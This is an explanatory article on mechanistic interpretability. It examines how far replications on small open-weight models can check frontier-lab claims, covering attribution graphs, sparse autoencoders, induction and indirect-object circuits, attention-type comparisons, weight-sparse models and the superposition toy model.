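# What small-scale replications can verify about frontier interpretability claims

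## Interpretability claims and what it means to replicate one

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Developers design a large language model's training process, but the model's algorithm is learned during training and encoded in billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Interpretability researchers try to recover parts of that algorithm. Much of the best-known work comes from the companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their time), because usually only those companies have access to the models' parameters. Outsiders mostly have to check a published result in a smaller open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. How much such a check can establish depends on the original claim and on how much of the experiment outsiders can repeat.

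### Inside a transformer

One example can illustrate most of the concepts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". A person would first work out that the state is Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. The researchers wanted to know whether the model also takes this step or has simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

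Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. A typical layer has attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions, so information computed at "Dallas" can reach the final "is". The MLP works within a single position, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

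A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the values that neurons and residual-stream vectors take, differ for every prompt. Nearly all the experiments in the cases below work with activations.

### The instruments

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and using only a few at a time. Researchers call such a direction a feature if they can match it to a describable concept, such as Texas.

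A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network used to search for features. It takes an activation vector h and computes a much longer vector z = f(Wh + b), where W and b are learned and f sets negative values to zero. Training pushes nearly all entries of z to zero while requiring the network to rebuild h from the few that remain. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most. A transcoder is built the same way, but it predicts an MLP's output from that MLP's input. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

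With a CLT in place of the MLPs, researchers can trace which features influenced which others on a given prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph. The Haiku graph, from a CLT with 30 million features, had a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features promoted "Austin". It also had a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

That graph describes an imperfect substitute for the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, reports that the substitute built from the largest CLT for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The researchers add correction terms for each prompt to make the outputs match exactly. The mechanisms may still differ, so they treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original model.

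Steering is one such intervention. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations, or turns chosen features up or down, and observes what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Haiku and switched on California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model then answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features that promote capitals made it name things that were not capitals.

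Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. Here, one would run the Oakland prompt, overwrite the activation of a single component k with its value from the Dallas prompt, and compute Δ(k) = F(patched run) − F(unpatched run), where F might be the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento". A large Δ(k) suggests that k carries information about which state is in question. Δ(k) does not measure information the prompts share, such as that the answer is a city. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the score is also sensitive to choices that look harmless, such as measuring F in probabilities instead of logits, which can change how the components rank.

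The logit lens needs only one prompt. It takes the residual stream vector partway through the network and applies the conversion into token scores that the model normally applies only at the end. This gives a rough reading of which words the vector already makes more likely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that this method captures only the vector's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers.

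### Five kinds of claim

Papers in this field rarely make a single claim. The Haiku paper makes at least five kinds, and each calls for different evidence.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Instance in Lindsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A technique recovers real information about a model's internals | Attribution graphs predict what happens when researchers suppress or swap features in Haiku |
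| Existence | Some representation or ability is present in a given model | Haiku has Texas features, and they are active on a prompt that never names the state |
| Mechanism | A behaviour comes about in a particular way, at a particular place in the network | Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, with a shortcut alongside |
| Rate | Something occurs with a certain frequency or strength | The graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried; features for a planned rhyme word appeared in about half of the poems examined |
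| Usefulness | A technique helps with a practical task | The method can sometimes flag worrying reasoning that the model's answers do not reveal, as an audit before release would need to |

One well-tested example is enough to establish an existence claim, and Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" for that reason. A failed search is much weaker evidence that a mechanism is absent. When they found no planned-word features in a poem, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had missed the features.

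Mechanism claims are harder to establish, because several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of one mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right and traced the conflict to differences in experimental method. Repeating either of the first two studies exactly would probably have led to the same explanation it gave originally.

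A rate is specific to the model, tool and prompts used to measure it. For the "quarter" in the Haiku paper, the researchers chose the prompts and judged which results were satisfactory, so there is little reason to expect the same figure from a different model with a different transcoder. To test whether a technique is useful, researchers need to compare it with whatever an auditor would otherwise have used. Sharkey and colleagues noted in early 2025 that fair comparisons on tasks not hand-picked to suit the method were still uncommon.

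### Why outsiders use small models

Every experiment described so far requires someone to read activations or overwrite them. The public interface to a closed model typically returns text and perhaps some token probabilities. The model behind it may not stay the same either. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026)<!-- -->

One study, which uses only open-weight models, points out that a provider can update a closed model without documenting the change, after which nobody outside can repeat earlier work on it. Anthropic put interactive versions of its Haiku graphs online, so outsiders can judge how the researchers read them, but outsiders cannot compute a graph for their own prompt on Haiku or redo the Texas swap.

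Outside researchers can run the method on other models. Anthropic released code for it in May 2025, and *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) names two models already studied with it, Google's Gemma-2-2b, with roughly two billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, with roughly one billion. Much larger open-weight models exist, but the instruments are expensive to build for them. In *circuit-tracer*, the paper that documents the code, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report support for models of up to 14 billion parameters and recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for Gemma-2 2B and up to 40 for larger models.

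Those figures apply only if somebody has already trained the transcoders. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues) say in a joint write-up that storing a one-billion-parameter Llama model's activations for one billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. They suggest smaller rolling buffers as a practical alternative. A CLT's decoder weights also grow with the square of the number of layers.

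Small-scale replications can study larger models than before. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) supplies ready-made SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 family, whose largest model has 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such tools, has since announced that circuit-tracer is no longer restricted to a short list of models, though someone still has to train transcoders for each new model.

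### Three ways to check a finding

A faithful reproduction reruns the original experiment with the same model, tools and protocol. It can expose errors in code, measurement or reporting. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents an automated evaluator that reruns interpretability experiments by an AI research agent. In one task, the rerun found a circuit (a set of components that together produce a behaviour) that overlapped with the one the agent had reported. But the circuit scored 0.72 rather than the reported 0.66, and the discrepancy recurred in all three evaluation runs. In another task, the evaluator found that removing the circuit the agent had identified as important had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

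If the numbers match, the reported procedure does produce the reported result. Agreement adds little support for the interpretation, though, because a misleading method will give the same misleading result when repeated. A faithful reproduction also needs a complete protocol. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tried to repeat one of the Haiku experiments on open models, notes that the original gives no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the replicators had to guess them.

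By replication, most people in this field mean running the same experiment on another model. Hanna and colleagues did this for the Dallas example on Gemma-2 2B, using a CLT with 2.5 million features. They found Texas features in the graph, multiplied their activations by −4, and set the California features to ten times their original value. On a slightly reworded prompt, the probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, while "Sacramento", previously outside the top five, rose to 0.30 and became the most likely answer.

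This is good evidence that the method works beyond Anthropic's own models and that the two-step route is not specific to Haiku. It isn't evidence that the original team measured Haiku correctly. The check also wasn't fully independent, since two of the four authors had worked on the Haiku paper and the other two were in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The joint write-up adds some independence, because EleutherAI and Goodfire each built their own implementation of the method.

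A failed replication on another model is hard to interpret. The original claim may be wrong, but the smaller model may also lack the ability, the transcoder may be too coarse, or the replicators may have chosen the wrong steering strength. Partial success is also common. For example, *Planning or Improvisation?* reproduced the shape of a published curve but did not find the internal features that were supposed to explain it.

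A known-answer test checks whether a method gives the right result in a case where that result is already known. The cleanest versions use small networks whose weights researchers have written by hand or compiled from a simple program. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* instead uses a trained model, GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied OpenAI language model. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a later year. Earlier researchers had traced this ability to MLP neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of years before it.

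Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a CLT with 589,824 features on the model and recovered features that favour larger numbers. But several of these depended less on the starting year than the known neurons do, and one influential feature favoured smaller numbers. Some of the mismatch may arise because Goodfire selected features using a single prompt, whereas the earlier work combined many. The earlier account is also only a partial reconstruction, so it is an imperfect standard for judging the CLT's features.

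The opposite control applies a method where there is nothing to find. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that interpretability methods can yield seemingly valid explanations even of random, untrained networks. Passing both tests is a reason to place some trust in a method, but the tests use systems far simpler than a frontier model and don't show what Haiku in particular contains.

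### Two directions of transfer

Researchers apply findings from small models to large ones and from large models to small ones. Sometimes they work out a mechanism in a small model, where they can examine every part, and expect large models to contain it too. They base this expectation on what Sharkey and colleagues call the universality hypothesis, that different networks learn similar features and circuits. The companies usually have to run the final test. If they don't find the mechanism in the large model, the finding still holds for the small model but applies less widely than people had hoped.

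Sometimes a company reports a finding in a large model and outsiders look for it in small ones. A positive result extends the claim to more models, but a null result may mean only that the small model is too weak. The joint write-up found that the behaviours and mechanisms in small models were often "less exciting" than those in Haiku, roughly as expected if some of them require a larger model.

Replicating a claim requires deciding what counts as the same finding. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes several separate standards. Components in two models might perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space.

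Trott tried some of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token. The models were four sizes of the open Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same data, with nine training runs per size that differed only in their random starting point. The heads tended to appear at a similar time in all four sizes, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in the larger models. Their position in the network varied much more. A claim that such heads form early in training would therefore have held across these models, but a claim about which layer they occupy might well have failed.

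## Attention circuits found in small models and traced in larger ones

The previous-token heads that Trott followed through the Pythia models and the induction heads that work with them form the best-known circuit in language models. Together they let a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers at Anthropic worked out this circuit in two-layer models, then argued that it explains much of what large models do. In 2022 a team from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and UC Berkeley traced a longer circuit that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name to finish a sentence. Other researchers have since looked for both circuits in larger models.

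### Induction heads

Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just reached the word "Mrs" again. To predict "Dursley", an induction circuit works in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of the first "Dursley" now holds a record that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In a later layer, at the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to positions whose record matches the current token. It finds "Dursley".
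3. The induction head copies what it found to the output, which raises the logit for "Dursley".

Researchers write the rule as A B … A → B. It works for any A and B, including random tokens, so the model isn't relying on memorised word pairs. It normally takes two layers, because the induction head uses the output of an earlier head. The rule can also make predictions worse. For example, if the story introduces a Mrs Potter after two mentions of Mrs Dursley, the model predicts "Potter" less well than it did before it developed induction heads.

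*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated string of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. Researchers can apply this test to any model whose activations they can read, without analysing its weights. The team applied it to 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared in a narrow window early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

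During the same period, the models acquired most of their in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The team measured this as the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. This improvement rose from under 0.15 nats (a unit of information) to about 0.4, and ended up roughly the same in small and large models.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They had strong causal evidence for small models without MLPs, where removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. They also altered the architecture so that a single layer could implement induction, and one-layer models then showed a jump in in-context learning that they otherwise lack. But they had no such removal experiments for their full-scale models, and only about 15 snapshots of each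 during training. For those models they relied on the similarity of the curves across sizes, an argument they labelled "analogy". They acknowledged that larger models have more heads, so other circuits that combine several heads could form at the same moment and account for much of the in-context learning.

Later work suggests this caution was justified. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head carries a compact encoding of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, such as translating English words into French. The researchers gave the models ten worked examples and a new question, then removed heads of each kind. Because many heads score fairly high on both measures, they spared the strongest function-vector heads when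 removing induction heads, and vice versa.

In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally, so studying only that model would have led to the wrong conclusion about the larger ones.

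Much of the disagreement with the 2022 paper comes from how in-context learning is defined. Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured accuracy on tasks taught by example. When they instead used the 2022 paper's measure, which is how much prediction improves between the 50th and 500th token, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar split. Removing function-vector heads did more harm on tasks taught by example, while the harm from removing induction heads grew with position in the text. Induction heads appeared at every size tested, but the claim that they drive in-context learning doesn't hold as most people now define the term.

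Removal experiments are also harder to interpret when other components can compensate. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing a model's five strongest induction heads eliminated 3.6% to 63.7% of its gain on repeated text, depending on the model, with the smallest losses in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on a synthetic task, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed somewhat above chance.

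Size can't be the whole explanation, because *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that groups of three or four heads were necessary for induction in three models with about one billion active parameters, all larger than GPT-2 large. The studies also chose the heads to remove in different ways.

### Indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. Their example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and it almost always prefers "Mary" to "John". Grammatically, Mary is the indirect object, so the task is known as indirect object identification (IOI). A simple rule is enough to solve it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The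 circuit implements the rule roughly as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads supply the same information by attending to the token just after the first "John".
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read that record and pass on a signal that turns later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the names in the sentence. With "John" suppressed they attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy that name to the output.

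The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes the signal along one route, such as from an S-inhibition head to a name mover, and leaves the other routes unchanged. They identified 26 heads, and when they replaced the output of each remaining attention head with an average, the model kept 87% of its usual logit difference between the two names.

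The team also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. When the team inserted a middle sentence about Mary, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect.

Even so, the account was incomplete. When the researchers knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over their function. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and the largest gap they found was 87% of the original logit difference. They explained only the attention heads, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

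Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up. A small set of heads again had most of the direct influence on the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names, so the exact circuit differed even within one family of models.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Two years later, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues made a much more systematic comparison in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They used the Pythia models, for which anyone can download 154 snapshots taken over 300 billion tokens of training. They measured behaviour in models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but searched for circuits only in models of up to 2.8 billion because larger ones needed too much compute.

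The four tasks were simple enough for small models:

- choosing the right name in IOI sentences;
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name;
- completing a span of years with a later year;
- making a verb agree with its subject.

An automated method scored the connections in each model and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of its performance. For the IOI task, the researchers also asked whether different models used the same algorithm. They first worked out the circuit in Pythia-160M at the end of training, then divided it into three stages. For each stage they calculated a ratio:

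r = (effect of heads of the expected type) / (effect of all heads that feed that stage)

At the output stage, for example, the expected heads are name movers and copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of names that have already appeared. The other ratios measure how much of the influence on the name movers comes from S-inhibition heads, and how much of the influence on the S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate-token heads. If a model switched to another method, unfamiliar heads should account for more of the influence, and the ratios should fall.

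The ratios stayed fairly high in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, generally above 50%, and above 70% at the output stage. They also remained stable through training once the circuit had formed, even though individual heads changed roles. One head in layer 4 of Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and performance held up.

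Larger models also tended to use more components for the same task, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. A researcher who had found name movers in Pythia-160M could therefore expect to find them in Pythia-2.8B, but would have to search for them again and would probably find more.

The standard for "same algorithm" is fairly loose here. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs for classifying heads can be arbitrary, and a head only had to score above average to count as an induction or duplicate-token head. High ratios show that familiar kinds of head account for most of the effect at each stage, but they don't rule out differences in what those heads pass to one another. The Pythia-160M circuit has no duplicate-token heads, while the larger ones do. Heads that lower the scores of names work against the right answer in GPT-2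 small but help in Pythia, because there they mostly lower the score of the repeated name.

The study gives firmer support to the claim about timing. Induction heads emerged in most of the Pythia models soon after two billion training tokens, close to what Olsson and colleagues had reported for Anthropic's private models. This is a useful outside check because a different team found the pattern in models trained on different data. However, the Pythia models share data and a training setup, which could partly explain why the timing is similar across sizes. The study also used tasks that small models can solve, and the researchers think trends might well differ on harder tasks, which allow more possible solutions.

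### Attention type and parameter count

All the Pythia models use the same type of attention. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then copies a weighted mix of those positions' values. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model is running.

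In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh removed attention heads in order of importance and counted how many removals it took to do 80% damage to performance on a task. The factual-recall column covers only facts that every model in the family knew, such as Paris being the capital of France.

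| Model | Attention | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Multi-head | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Multi-head | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Multi-head | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Models differ far more between families than between sizes within a family, and Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than parameter count does. In Qwen2.5, removing all the attention heads in the first layer cut factual accuracy by 36% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but by 97% and 93% in the two larger ones. Venkatesh describes this as a phase transition, in which factual recall depends on a single bottleneck above a critical size between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The evidence for the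 smallest model is inconsistent, since the results table gives one removal and the text gives eight.

The counts in the two families aren't quite comparable. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12 query heads share two sets of keys and values, so a single removal can disable six heads, compared with one in Pythia. Six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could therefore affect up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 needed in Pythia-1.4B for the same induction task. Some of the apparent concentration in Qwen2.5-1.5B may come from counting removals instead of query heads.

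The bottleneck may not be specific to factual recall either. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same first-layer head ranked highest for both facts and IOI, which would make sense if most of the model's computation depended on this group of heads. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer on the IOI task, which did no damage. Measuring how the first-layer removal affects the model's performance on unrelated text would better test whether the bottleneck is specific to these tasks.

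Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenisers and training recipes, and the factual prompts had different formats. Venkatesh says that isolating the effect of attention would take matched models trained with and without grouped queries.

Whether a model appears to have an induction circuit also depends on the measurement. Venkatesh found no measurable induction circuit in Pythia-160M, which did worse than chance at predicting the repeated token. But *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives the same model an induction score of 0.978 out of 1, the highest of eight small models. That score measures where a head attends, and a head can attend to the right token without the model predicting it. A similar difference in measurement may explain why Pythia's IOI circuits seem to grow with model size in one study but not in the other. Tigges and colleagues counted the parts needed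 to preserve a behaviour, while Venkatesh counted the removals needed to break it.

On balance, these findings limit extrapolation more than they support it. They suggest that larger models need not be harder to study, and Venkatesh notes that most deployed frontier models already use grouped-query attention or something similar. But knowing where a task depends on attention in Pythia would help little in predicting where it does in Qwen2.5. Even within Qwen2.5, the most important IOI heads are in the last layer of the smallest model and the first layer of the other two. Anyone using a small model as a stand-in for a large one should at least match the type of attention and test more than one size.

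### Training models to have readable circuits

The studies so far analyze circuits in existing models. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to train models whose circuits are easier to read, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

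A neuron in an ordinary, dense model connects to every channel of the residual stream, while one in a sparse model can read from and write to only a few, which limits how much the model can spread a concept across many components. The researchers wrote 20 simple coding tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

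One of the tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two main steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the value that gives its type. The model then outputs the matching mark.

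The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Keeping only the circuits preserved performance on the tasks, and removing them severely damaged it. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute that average and make the model close a nested list wrongly, and the full model did make this mistake.

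Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers write that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters is still difficult. They don't expect the approach ever to produce a frontier model.

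For large models, the value of the method depends on whether dense models contain similar circuits. The team tested this by training sparse models alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense one, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark where a double one belonged. A similar edit on another coding task had a weaker effect. These results are encouraging, but both the sparse and dense models are tiny.

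Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and use their circuits as a guide to what to look for in frontier models. That would work if the same circuit patterns recur across model sizes and in both sparse and dense networks. As preliminary support, they report that mostly the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict. But this is weak evidence that their circuits are similar, because two models can make similar errors through different mechanisms.

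### How far the tests reach

Pythia-2.8B appears to be the largest model in which anyone has checked the three-stage IOI algorithm this way. Developers of leading closed models generally don't publish parameter counts, but a model with one trillion parameters would be about 350 times larger. Pythia models also lack the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and Tigges and colleagues did not study how that training affects circuits.

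*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) removed the 1% or 3% of attention heads with the highest induction scores from Llama-3-8B and from InternLM2-20B, a Chinese open-weight model. The paper concludes that these heads are essential for pattern matching. Yin and Steinhardt later showed that some of the damage from removing induction heads can come from heads that also act as function-vector heads.

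Two related results concern a mechanism found at 70 billion parameters, though neither tests exactly these circuits. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B continues abstract patterns. They found early heads that replace tokens with abstract variables, middle heads that perform induction over those variables, and late heads that turn the predicted variable back into a token. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) then trained small transformers from scratch on such a task and reproduced some signs of this mechanism, including the early heads.

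The other result comes from Chinchilla, DeepMind's closed 70-billion-parameter model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) used activation patching and related methods to find the components that choose the letter in a multiple-choice question. The methods worked at this scale, but their explanation was only partly successful, because it did not fully account for the attention heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced the usual answer letters with random labels.

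There seems to be no published test of either the literal induction circuit or the IOI circuit in a model above 70 billion parameters. Companies with access to larger models have tools that could help test them. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic method that explains where a head attends in terms of pairs of features. Anthropic has since used this kind of analysis, in its Transformer Circuits Thread, on a "fuzzy poetry induction head". From the end of "gleam", this head attends to the line break after "dream", and the match depends on the shared vowel sound. An ordinary induction head would need the same token to appear twice. Olsson and colleagues had predicted this looser matching in large models, but one example can't show how much in-context learning depends on it.

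## Superposition: a toy-model explanation tested on large models

The circuits described so far consist mainly of attention heads. MLP neurons have been harder to explain because many of them seem polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The classic example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and Harvard showed how superposition could produce such neurons, using a network small enough to analyse by hand. Their result became one of the main reasons for training SAEs on large models. In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire argued that the field had misread the early evidence and that most neurons in large models have a recognisable function.

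### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it into m numbers, and tries to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix with one column per feature, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring x̂ close to x. Because m is smaller than n, not every feature can have its own dimension.

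Suppose a network has five features to represent in two dimensions. If most features are present most of the time, the trained network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and does not represent the other three. If the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, the network can store all five. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes that the columns of W can then form a regular polygon. With five features this is a pentagon, in which neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees.

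Since the directions overlap, each feature disturbs the outputs for the others. The sizes of these disturbances appear in WᵀW, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the interference matrix. If every column of W has a length of about 1.2, a feature of strength 1 contributes 1.45 to its own output, 1.45 × cos 72° = 0.45 to each neighbour's, and 1.45 × cos 144° = −1.17 to each of the other two. Setting every offset in b to −0.45 cancels the interference between neighbours, and the ReLU removes the negative values. A single feature therefore comes through perfectly, but two at once do not:

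| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, the network loses both features that are present and outputs one that is absent.

This is a good trade only if such collisions are rare. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about one input in a thousand. The pentagon's average squared error is then about 0.0013, compared with 0.03 for a network that stores two features perfectly and guesses the average for the rest. If each feature is present half the time, the pentagon's error rises to 1.5 and the other network's to only 0.75. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) mathematically analyses the regime between storing features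 separately and storing all of them, where some features overlap and the network drops others.

The pentagon also shows where polysemantic neurons might come from. If feature 1 points along the first of the two dimensions, that dimension takes the value 1.2 for feature 1, 0.37 for features 2 and 5, and −0.97 for features 3 and 4. Someone studying that dimension alone would see it respond to all five features.

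### Why the field turned to sparse autoencoders

The toy model shows that training can produce superposition. It can't show that training does so in a language model, because its designers chose the number of features and how often each one occurs, and nobody knows those quantities for a language model.

Neurons in early language models were hard to interpret, as the hypothesis predicted. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons from a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale of interpretability. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that the rater could not suggest any interpretation of it, while a typical feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored 12. An SAE is a wider network trained to separate a model's features, which makes sense if those features are overlapping directions. Anthropic later trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, and others have trained them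 on open-weight models.

Readable SAE features are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because SAEs are trained to produce sparse features whatever the original network is doing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) notes that SAEs are among the methods that can seem to explain even an untrained network. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

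Superposition has also shaped how Anthropic studies circuits. In the pentagon, WᵀW links features 1 and 2 with a weight of 0.45, although the two are unrelated. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such links interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They consider these weights a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single prompts to general accounts of a model's circuits, and say that avoiding them was the main motivation for studying attribution graphs. If superposition turned out to be rare in large models, much of this difficulty might disappear.

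### The argument that neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata helped find the InceptionV1 circuit that first served as an example of superposition, and later started OpenAI's 2023 project on explaining neurons automatically. By its most generous measure, that project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, has since reversed position. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Cammarata presented as a working hypothesis, argues that "superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1".

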